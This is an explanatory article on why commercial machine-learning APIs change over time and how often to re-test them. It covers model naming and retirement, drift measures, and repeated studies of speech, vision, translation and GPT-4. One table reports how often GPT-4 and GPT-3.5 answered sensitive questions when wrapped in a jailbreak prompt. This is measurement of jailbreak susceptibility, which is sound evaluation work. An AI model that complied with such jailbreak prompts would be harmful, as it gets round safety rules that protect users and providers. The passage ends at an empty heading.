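# Re-testing commercial machine-learning APIs: why their performance changes and how often to measure it

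## Commercial machine-learning APIs and what it means for one to drift

A commercial machine-learning API (application programming interface) is a paid online service that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, runs a model on the provider's machines, and returns the output. The customer pays per request and doesn't have to train or host a model. The provider can change the model, so the service may return different answers in September than it did in March, even if the customer's own code is the same. An accuracy figure measured in March may therefore no longer hold.

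For example, a customer might send a speech recognition API a one-second recording of someone saying "seven" and get back the label "seven" with a confidence score of 93%. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *HAPI*, a dataset of about 1.76 million answers from commercial APIs, that the score can matter as much as the label. A customer might accept every answer above 90% and pass the rest to staff. If an update lowers the scores without changing any labels, the staff have many more recordings to check.

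A request to a language model contains a prompt and often settings such as the temperature. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. In the summer of 2026, a Google customer posted on the company's developer forum under the title *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*. Each of the customer's requests contained a text prompt and 33 sound clips of about a second, and the model returned a table with a category and a score from 0 to 100 for each clip. The customer reported that the answers had recently become less consistent, even though the settings had stayed the same since 15 April, with the temperature at zero. The customer asked whether Google had swapped the model and whether any model name always referred to the same version.

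The customer had to ask because outsiders can't see what runs behind an endpoint. An endpoint is one model as one provider serves it at one address. It depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the software and chips that run them, the default settings, and filters that screen requests and answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list reasons why a provider might change these. It might want to speed up answers, block a new trick for getting round the model's safety rules, or cut costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. Some providers, they add, might switch to lighter models at busy hours. They present most of these as possibilities and don't count how often each happens. They say more firmly that users "have no practical way to verify" that an endpoint has stayed the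 same, a problem they set out to reduce.

### Moving names and snapshots

Providers do give customers some control, through the model name in the request. A snapshot is a version, usually with a date in its name, that the provider says will stay fixed until withdrawn. OpenAI writes in *GPT-5.6 Sol*, its reference page for that model, that snapshots "let you lock in a specific version of the model". A moving name is one that the provider can redirect to a newer version.

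OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 13 January 2026 the company pointed the speech-to-text name gpt-4o-mini-transcribe to a snapshot from 15 December 2025. Customers who used that name got the new version, and those who wanted the old one could keep it by using gpt-4o-mini-transcribe-2025-03-20 instead. Another name, chat-latest, is meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI released or updated the model behind it five times between 5 May and 7 October 2026.

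A missing date doesn't reliably show whether a model name can later point to a different version. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, used dated names for its snapshots until the 4.6 generation, and the undated claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and any update is released under a new name. OpenAI's only listed snapshot for GPT-5.6 Sol is also undated.

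Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name switches to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker promise than Anthropic's. Google's own example of a stable name is gemini-3.5-flash, a model released on 19 May 2026, but since 8 October a newer model, gemini-3.6-flash, has answered requests to that name. On the same day, gemini-3.8-flash took over requests to gemini-3.7-flash, which had been on general release for eight weeks. In September, Google had described its older 2.5 models as not deprecated and available until further notice. Since 1 December, however, requests to gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests to gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints the company's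 announcements.

Rerouting of this kind is worse for an evaluator than an ordinary withdrawal, because the test runs to the end and produces an accuracy figure for one model under the name of another. In an older version of Google's *Gemini deprecations*, a shutdown meant that the endpoint was gone. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to a retired model still fails with an error, which an evaluator notices at once.

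Providers also retire models, which limits how long anyone can keep testing the same one. OpenAI will shut down its December 2025 transcription snapshot on 26 February 2027, about 14 months after releasing it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. Anthropic acknowledges that one downside of its retirement policy is that researchers lose access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies".

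| Provider | Names that move | Names meant to stay fixed | Minimum notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undated names with dated snapshots behind them; chat-latest | Dated snapshots, and some undated names | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | Undated aliases of models before the 4.6 generation | Dated names; undated names from 4.6 on | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
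| Google | Names ending in "latest" | Stable names, with the exceptions above | 2 weeks for previews | Newer models answer requests to several retired names |

Actual notice can fall short of the general rule. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months ahead.

Even when a model snapshot is fixed, other parts of the service can change. Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model name constant but reserves the right to change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each token). It says such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to act differently. OpenAI reported on 3 February 2026 that it had made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster without changing the weights. On 25 September, it fixed a fault in image encoding that had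 degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Results from image tests run in those three days were now out of date, although the model names had not changed.

### API drift and data drift

API drift is a change over time in what an API returns for the same inputs, whereas data drift is a change in the inputs. If a call centre starts to serve a region with an unfamiliar accent, its speech recognition may become less accurate even though the API would transcribe every old recording exactly as before. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on monitoring commonly assumed the deployed model was fixed and attributed a loss of performance to the data. With a commercial API, the model and the data can both change at the same time.

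The evaluator can tell them apart by running the same test set each time. One complete run of that set against an API on a given date is called a wave, and a difference between two waves cannot come from the customer's data. The customer on Google's forum had no such comparison. The complaint was about "the same kind of audio", so the newer clips may have been harder. Sending the April clips again in August would have ruled out data drift. Google's release notes for July and early August list no change to that model. They do list the deprecation of the temperature setting on 21 July, but it is unclear whether this affected the customer's requests.

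Language models are nondeterministic, meaning that their output for identical requests varies even when nobody has changed anything on purpose. Some of this variation is deliberate and comes from the temperature setting. The rest, Chauvin and colleagues explain, arises because servers process requests in batches, where the other requests slightly alter the arithmetic, and because successive requests may run on different chips. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate variation. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much the answers differ between two runs on the same day before interpreting a difference between April and August, which could be due to chance.

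### Accuracy, prediction overlap and standard error

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the API gets right. Write f(x, t) for the API's answer to input x at date t, and y for the correct answer. With n inputs,

accuracy at t = (number of inputs where f(x, t) = y) / n.

Prediction overlap, a measure that Chen and colleagues apply to commercial APIs, leaves the correct answer out and compares the API with itself:

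overlap between t₁ and t₂ = (number of inputs where f(x, t₁) = f(x, t₂)) / n.

An overlap of 1 means that every answer stayed the same. Accuracy can stay the same even when overlap falls. Suppose an API answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in the first wave, and an update then corrects 50 wrong answers but makes 50 correct ones wrong. Accuracy is 80% in both waves, while overlap is at most 90%. The service got worse for a customer who depended on the 50 answers that are now wrong, but the accuracy figure doesn't show this. Accuracy can change only when answers change, so the change in accuracy is never larger than one minus the overlap.

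Overlap works better for labels than for prose. A language model can word the same correct answer in two ways, so the evaluator first has to extract the answer itself, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or a final number. Nondeterminism also reduces overlap below 1 even when the service has not changed.

Standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured accuracy, given the number of questions. A test set is a sample from all the questions one might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Each question scores 1 or 0. If the true accuracy is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

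standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 0.013 (1.3 percentage points). A range of two standard errors either way, from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%, would contain the true value about 95 times in 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about separate passages.

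This error applies to a single wave. When two waves use the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set affects both similarly, so the comparison can be more precise than their separate errors suggest.

### Two meanings of "updating a benchmark"

Updating a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers) can mean either re-measurement or question renewal. Re-measurement is running the same questions on the same API again to detect whether the service has changed since the last round of testing. Question renewal is replacing or adding questions, because a model whose training text included the old questions and their answers can score well by recall.

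Re-running a test and renewing its questions address different problems. A snapshot with fixed weights cannot learn the questions between one wave of testing and the next, so renewing them does little for a comparison of that snapshot with itself. A change in the serving software is still a reason to re-run the test. A new model may have seen the questions in training, and re-running them will not reveal that. API names that move to newer versions are exposed to both problems, because the next version may behave differently and may have been trained on newer data.

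Changing the questions while re-testing an API spoils the comparison. If accuracy falls from 80% on the old questions in January to 74% on new ones in July, the API may have become worse or the new questions may be harder. An evaluator can separate the two effects by running both sets in July, though this requires a second test. Re-testing can also conflict with keeping questions private, since each round sends the provider another copy of them.

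### What a wave costs and what a gap risks

Chen and colleagues recorded a price of $60 per 10,000 requests for Google's speech API in 2022. At that rate, testing it once on 2,000 spoken digits cost $12, and testing it once on their largest speech test set, 64,727 short commands, cost about $390. For language models, the cost depends mostly on the length of the output. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026. Asking it a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of 2,000 tokens, costs $21. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens per question, the same test costs about $200. At the same rates, an evaluator who tests thirty models and repeats each question five times pays about $30,000.

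Testing less often saves money but leaves published figures out of date for longer after an API changes. If a change is equally likely on any day between two waves of testing, the outdated figure stands for half the gap on average, or about six months with yearly tests. Testing twice as often halves that delay but doubles the bill. OpenAI's *Model optimization* says developers must "constantly measure" their applications but gives no interval. One can calculate the best interval from the price of a wave, the harm an outdated figure does and the rate at which APIs change, but estimating that rate requires repeated waves.

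## Repeated tests of vision, speech and text APIs

HAPI is the largest dataset of repeated API tests outside language models. Chen and colleagues built it from 1,761,417 API answers between 2020 and 2022. Smaller studies repeatedly tested image-labelling, face-analysis and translation services, with the most recent study running until June 2026. Some of these services no longer exist, so every accuracy figure below describes a service on the date of its test.

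### The design and results of HAPI

Chen and colleagues chose six tasks and tested three APIs on each. In three of the tasks, the API returns a single label: which command a speaker gave, whether a review is positive or negative (sentiment analysis), or which emotion a face shows. They ran each of these APIs on four public test sets in March 2020, in February or April 2021, and in May 2022. In the other three tasks, the API returns an answer with several parts: the objects in a photo, the writing in a street scene, or the people, places and organisations in a text. They ran each of these APIs on three test sets in September or October 2020 and again in February or March 2022. In total, they tested 36 + 27 = 63 pairs of an API and a test set.

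Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs. Chen and colleagues don't say how large a difference had to be to count as a shift, but in their published accuracies for the 36 single-label pairs, accuracy changed in 20 pairs, and in 14 of those it changed by at least one percentage point. One update to an API can affect all its test sets at once, so the pairs are not independent and the 60% is not the chance that any given API will change.

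The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for some of the single-label pairs.

| API | Test set | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech | DIGIT (spoken digits) | 74.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| Google speech | DIGIT | 30.1 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Microsoft speech | DIGIT | 82.7 | 81.1 | 78.3 |
| IBM speech | AMNIST (spoken digits) | 98.3 | 91.2 | 98.5 |
| IBM speech | CMD (short commands) | 80.6 | 80.6 | 90.9 |
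| Amazon sentiment | IMDB (film reviews) | 79.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Amazon sentiment | WAIMAI (Chinese delivery reviews) | 82.4 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Google sentiment | IMDB | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Microsoft facial emotion | FER+ | 81.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Google facial emotion | EXPW | 66.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The same API could get better on one test set and worse on another. Amazon's sentiment API improved on delivery reviews and got worse on film reviews. Google's vision API lost 1 point on PASCAL, a set of 11,540 photos, and gained 3.7 points on MIR, another photo set. Everypixel, a smaller provider, had the largest fall. Its accuracy on the COCO photo set dropped from 47% in 2020 to 27% in 2022. Google's accuracy on COCO rose by 1 point in that time, so a customer who tested both in 2020 and chose Everypixel for its higher accuracy would have had the less accurate API by 2022.

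Other services hardly changed. In 8 of the 12 facial emotion pairs, accuracy was identical in all three waves, and the largest change was 3 points, for Microsoft on FER+. Baidu's sentiment API gave nearly all of about 120,000 reviews the same label each time. Speech APIs, however, changed on every test set, so an evaluator who tests all these services equally often will spend part of the budget on services that hardly change.

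### Fixes and new errors

Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of IBM's speech API on the 2,000 recordings in DIGIT rose by about 4 points, in Chen and colleagues' rounding. Prediction overlap was 79.4%, so 20.6% of the answers changed. Let F be the share of recordings that went from wrong to right, E the share that went from right to wrong, and W the share that went from one wrong answer to another. Then, in percentage points,

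F − E = 4

F + E + W = 20.6.

W can't be negative, so F + E is at most 20.6. Subtracting the first equation leaves 2E ≤ 16.6, or E ≤ 8.3. Up to 8.3% of the recordings, 166 out of 2,000, may have gone from right to wrong in a year when accuracy rose. With the unrounded rise of 3.3 points, the limit is about 8.7%.

This is only an upper limit. E could be zero if IBM's update fixed 4% of the answers and swapped one wrong digit for another in a further 16.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the update did break some correct answers, but overlap and accuracy alone don't prove it. Proving it would require counting the individual answers, which the dataset contains.

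On a task with only two labels, every changed answer is either a fix or a new error, so the share of changed labels and the change in accuracy are enough to calculate the number of each. Amazon's sentiment API changed 11.4% of its labels on film reviews between waves, averaged over the three possible pairs. Averaged the same way, its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. So about 6% of the reviews, some 1,500 of 25,000, went from right to wrong, and a little over 5% went from wrong to right.

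### Confidence scores and speakers' accents

Chen and colleagues also measured confidence movement, the average change in an API's confidence score on inputs whose label stayed the same between two dates. For Microsoft's speech API on DIGIT, confidence rose by 31.7 points from 2020 to 2021 while accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Everypixel's confidence rose on all its test sets, although its accuracy dropped.

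Suppose a customer's staff check only the answers that score 90% or less. In 2020, the API transcribes "nine" as "five" with a score of 65%, and the staff correct it. After the update, it makes the same mistake with a score of 97%, and the customer's software accepts it. The staff now have fewer recordings to check, which may look like progress, but more errors go uncorrected. Keeping the old threshold is therefore unsafe even if accuracy has barely changed. The customer needs a new set of labelled recordings to find the score above which answers are reliable enough.

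Group disparity, the fourth measure, is the accuracy for the best-served group of people minus the accuracy for the worst-served group. On DIGIT, which has speakers with American, French and German accents, Google's accuracy rose over the period, but so did the disparity between accents. On AMNIST, Microsoft's overall accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, but its disparity changed by more than 3 points. James Zou, one of the dataset's creators, recommended in Stanford HAI's *A Consumer Reports for AI Services* (2023) that providers test their updates on more diverse data.

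The disparity figures are weaker evidence than the accuracies. AMNIST covers 15 accents, and the gap between the best and worst of 15 groups is sensitive to chance, especially if some groups are small. Chen and colleagues give no error bars.

### Image labels tested every eight days

In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) tested far more often. They sent 1,650 photos from their own research group and 5,000 public ones to the image-labelling APIs of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They did this 22 times, about eight days apart, in two periods between April 2018 and March 2019. Each time, they recorded the label with the highest confidence. They call the services A, B and C without revealing which is which.

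At service A, the top label changed for 16.19% of the group's own photos and 5.85% of the public ones. Where the label stayed the same, its confidence changed negligibly. Two of the services also changed their use of capital letters, which can break a program that looks for an exact word. Customers could not see that a model had changed or ask for the earlier one.

These are measurements of change, not accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020), gives examples from November 2018 and March 2019. The top label for one photo changed from "tennis" to "sports", and for another from "skiing" to "snow", but neither new label is wrong.

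Such a change can still do damage. The follow-up describes an imaginary engineer who builds a fall detector for a care home around the label "person". Three months later the API labels some of the people "child", and the staff have to check far too many images by hand. As a remedy, the follow-up proposes a program that sends a small set of images from the customer's application to the API on a schedule. The program raises an error if the labels or scores have changed more than the customer allows.

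### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well face-analysis APIs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could tell men from women. All three made the most errors on women with darker skin. The companies received the results in December, and the public report naming them appeared in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

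All three companies had released new versions by then. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for women with darker skin, and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

The audit may have caused these improvements. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and accuracy improved most for the group that the audit had drawn attention to. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. The error rate for women with darker skin was 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. But nobody had run this test on either company in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Large gains also happen without an audit of this kind. Google's speech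 API, for example, gained 24 points on DIGIT in about a year.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a later test, run on 1,600 celebrity photos in October 2019, after Amazon had also been publicly audited. For telling men from women, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon. With 400 photos in each group, those gaps amount to one photo and two photos. At Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited, the gap was 19.10 points. For guessing a person's age, which the earlier audits hadn't covered, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points.

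The age gaps would probably be smaller if the two companies had improved at analysing faces in general, so the pattern fits better with the companies fixing the fault that newspapers had reported. This isn't proof, because age is harder to guess than gender and Clarifai had no earlier result for comparison. The audits probably sped up the repair of gender classification at the companies they named. How much of the improvement the audits caused is unknown, because measuring that would require an earlier test of companies outside the audit.

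The re-audit also shows why a provider's own figures may not be comparable with an outsider's. IBM published an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, but it had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. The re-audit found an error rate of 16.97% for the same group.

No one can extend this series for all the original companies. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) left out Microsoft's face API because it didn't offer gender recognition, and IBM's visual recognition service because IBM had deprecated it.

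### Translation services up to 2026

In the newest of these studies, *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) sent the same 2,100 sentences about health and other subjects to Google's and Microsoft's translation APIs in the spring of 2023, between April and July 2025, and in May and June 2026. They tested translation from and into English, for 36 languages in the latest round. One of their measures is chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a human one. They scored all three rounds with the same version of the software, so a new scoring method can't explain the differences between rounds.

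Google's score for Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. The 2025 score is well below 45, which Bansal and colleagues treat as the minimum for a usable translation. Microsoft's translations out of English got worse in 2025 for almost every language, and most improved again in 2026. Pashto recovered only slightly, falling from 46.6 to 37.8 and then rising to 39.5. Google's scores for the more widely spoken languages rose a little in 2025 and fell in 2026. For example, Arabic into English went from 69.6 to 70.9 and then to 69.2.

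Google Translate has been sampled much more often. In *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) used translations of 1,371 sentences between English, German, Italian and Chinese, which they had collected every week from May 2018 to March 2024. They saw little variation from week to week, so they kept roughly one set of translations a month. After they removed sets with identical scores, 56 to 63 remained for each pair of languages, out of about 70 months. The service's output therefore changed in most months, usually by a small amount. A yearly test would show only the combined effect of about a dozen such changes.

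To test scoring methods, Wu and colleagues assumed that a newer translation is a better one, though they admit that this may not always hold. Their scores generally rise over the six years, but the drops that Bansal and colleagues found make the assumption risky for any single year, at least in other languages.

For speech, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) covers tests of eight services on speech slurred by weak muscle control. The tests ran only once, on 17 and 18 September 2025. The paper includes a warning that providers revise their APIs without version guarantees. Its code is public, so others could repeat the tests.

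### When a change happened, and why

When two waves a year apart differ, the service changed at least once in between, but the waves don't show when or how many times. They can also miss a change completely. IBM's accuracy on AMNIST was 98.3% in 2020 and 98.5% in 2022, and those two waves alone would have missed the 91.2% measured in 2021. Even with the 2021 wave, the period of lower accuracy may have lasted for days or for most of two years. The drop in Google's Somali translations is just as hard to date.

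Testing more often narrows the period in which a change could have happened. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with multi-part answers in August 2022, five or six months after the previous wave. By then, the accuracy of IBM's name-finding API on one test set had fallen from 50% to 45%, and Google's API for reading street signs had changed its answers on more than 80% of the images in another. They then planned to repeat the tests every six months. Cummaudo and colleagues could date a change to within about eight days, unless it happened in the three months between their two test periods.

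Repeated tests on the same inputs can show when an API's performance changed, but not whether the provider retrained the model, altered the software around it or introduced a fault. If the test images are new each time, an evaluator must also rule out a change in the data. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) tested face-matching services on recent web photos in 2022 and on newer photos in 2024. Amazon's service did better the second time. When they ran the 2024 service on the 2022 photos, it still did better than it had in 2022, so easier photos couldn't explain the improvement. They concluded that Amazon had probably changed its model. They couldn't repeat the test for a fifth service, Verigram, because they no longer had access to it.

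Some of the changed answers may be due to nondeterminism. *mu-bench* (2026), a test of speech transcription, sent every recording to each API twice in a row. Google, Microsoft's Azure and Deepgram returned a different transcript for at most 0.3% of the recordings. ElevenLabs did so for 20% and OpenAI for 45%, though the error rate moved by no more than 0.4 points. A yearly comparison of OpenAI's transcripts would therefore find only about 55% of them identical even if OpenAI had changed nothing. HAPI has no same-day repeat, but the 2026 result makes it unlikely that chance explains much of the change in Google's and Microsoft's speech APIs, provided that the older versions were as consistent.

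## Repeated tests of language-model APIs

Unlike speech and image-labelling APIs, which return their answers in a fixed form, a language model may reason at length or answer at once, add text around the answer, or refuse. An update can change any of these behaviours, and therefore the model's test score, even if the model could still solve the same problems. In the summer of 2023, researchers argued over whether GPT-4 had become less capable or had only changed how it responded.

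### The prime-number test of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. All three researchers had also worked on HAPI. They gave the same questions to two snapshots of each model that OpenAI offered, one from March 2023 and one from June.

One task in the first version of the paper was to decide whether a number was prime. Each of the 500 prompts told the model to think step by step and then answer yes or no. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. *Fortune* covered the study in Confino's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…* (2023), whose headline ended with GPT-4's two scores, rounded to 98% and 2%.

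Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and some thought OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied this. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence for the rumour in the study, and noted that Zaharia himself had said the paper didn't suggest it.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected mainly that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the same four snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were about equally bad at the task.

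Some arithmetic shows how much the choice of numbers matters. Let π be the share of primes in the test, a the share of primes that the model labels correctly, and b the share of composites that it labels correctly. Then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)b.

A model that always answers "prime" has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores π, and one that always answers "composite" scores 1 − π. If the test contains only primes, π is 1, and switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" lowers the score from 100% to 0%. If the test has equal numbers of primes and composites, both models score 50%.

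### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A change in its default answer would be a change in behaviour. A model gains its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive process that the provider doesn't repeat for the same model. Providers then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training. A model's capabilities should therefore stay much the same while its behaviour varies.

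They also doubted that the March version of GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, it listed the 33 odd primes that might divide the number and correctly answered that none did. But it showed no divisions, so the answer could have been a guess.

The revised paper includes a second run on 19,997, in which the March version wrote out all 33 quotients. But written steps don't prove that the number was actually checked. For 4,323, the same version wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder" and concluded that the number was prime, although 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323.

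### The revised figures

For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites and added other tasks. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Code: accepted as returned | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
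| Code: accepted once other text was removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt: answered directly | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4's score on primes and composites fell 33 points between March and June, to 51.1%. The fall is smaller than in the first version but still far too large to be chance, since the standard errors with 1,000 questions are 1.2 points for March and 1.6 for June. A model that always gave the same answer would get about the same score as GPT-4 did in June.

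The March score is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's test. A model that almost always answers "prime" would score about 50% on the new set, but GPT-4 scored 84.0%. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right (2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4). The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out every number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take shortcuts. The revised paper's composites include at least one easier number, 4,323. The March version may often have been able to spot small factors without being able to carry out the full check.

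Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the June version's failure to follow the instruction to think step by step. Its answers on this task averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 for the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had also noticed that the June version left out the reasoning. They thought this did not affect their argument, because the March version's reasoning only appeared to check the divisors.

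The second mathematical task in the revised paper is better evidence on this point. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, then 68, then 100, then 1.

Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4 got 27.0% right in March and 32.0% in June. With it, the March version got 83.6% and the June version 35.2%. The instruction raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March and 3.2 in June, when GPT-4 usually answered that the range contained exactly one happy number.

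Reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 56.6 points, so it was more than a pretence, at least on this task, and Narayanan and Kapoor were probably too dismissive of it. Their distinction between capability and behaviour still fits the result. June did slightly better than March when neither version reasoned, but it no longer responded to a common instruction that had prompted March to reason. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. But an evaluator who runs the same prompts in every wave measures behaviour, and can't tell from a lower score alone whether the model has lost a capability.

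Their reason for expecting capabilities to stay the same applies only to updates that fine-tune an existing model. A provider can instead point a moving name at a separately trained model, and then capabilities may change as well.

### Formatting and correctness

For the code task, the models attempted 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise website that tests submitted programs. The prompt asked for code only, but in June GPT-4 put formatting marks (three quote marks and the word "python") around its programs. These marks display code neatly in a chat window, but they made the programs fail when submitted unedited. LeetCode accepted 26 of GPT-4's 50 answers in March and 5 in June.

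Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had penalized the newer model for trying to be helpful and hadn't evaluated whether the code was correct. The second objection is not quite right, because LeetCode accepted a program only if it passed the tests. But the score combined correctness and format, so a reader couldn't tell which had got worse.

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, and LeetCode then accepted 26 answers from the March version and 35 from the June version. With 50 problems, the standard error is about 7 points, so this rise from 52% to 70% might partly be luck, but the fall from 52% to 10% with the extra text left in is too large to be luck. GPT-4 probably got no worse at writing code, and a customer whose software already removed the extra text would have lost nothing. For a customer who ran the answers directly, most of the code that used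 to work stopped working. Chen and colleagues still count the extra text as a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only.

Formatting can also make a model seem to improve. The revised paper includes a test of a question-answering program built with LangChain, a software library for working with language models. GPT-4's exact-match score in this program rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The program required answers in a particular format, which the March version often didn't follow. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the program returned an error message.

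A very strict scoring rule can make a small change in a model's output look like a huge change in performance. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to give a yes-or-no answer inside square brackets. By their count, it followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. In June it still used the brackets but wrote the answer with a capital letter.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes do real harm. Finding prompts that suit an application takes work, and an update can make them useless. A customer gains little from knowing that the model could still do the job with a different prompt.

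### How much of the change was chance

Chen and colleagues also asked the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. To measure randomness, they ran each version twice. The answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%. These two rates are for GPT-3.5 on this survey and may not apply to GPT-4 or to tasks with longer answers. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it tended to reply that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

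GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. By the calculation used earlier for IBM's speech API, between 4.2% and 8.2% of GPT-4's answers went from right to wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so as many as 14% may have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes would have happened even with an unchanged model, but we can't tell how many without a same-version comparison for the exam.

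### Two openly labelled versions

Another objection is that the two versions the study compared "were explicitly not the same version", as Chauvin and colleagues put it. OpenAI announced on 13 June 2023, in *Function calling and other API updates*, that the undated names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to the new versions on 27 June. Customers who wanted the March versions could ask for them by their dated names, such as gpt-4-0314.

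The study therefore shows what customers who used the name gpt-4 experienced when OpenAI pointed that name to a newer snapshot. It is not evidence that OpenAI secretly changed a snapshot. Customers had two weeks' notice, but no list of the tasks on which the new version would do worse. The programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, but still thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

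On 20 July, the day after the *Fortune* article, OpenAI added to its announcement that most of its measurements had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. It also promised not to change dated versions in ways that would affect their outputs. The study couldn't test this promise, because that requires testing the same dated version more than once. Chauvin and colleagues later monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints and detected no changes.

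Like other snapshots, the March versions were temporary. OpenAI first planned to withdraw them on 13 September 2023, three months after announcing their replacements. After customers objected, it kept them available until at least June 2024.

### Small changes in ChatLog

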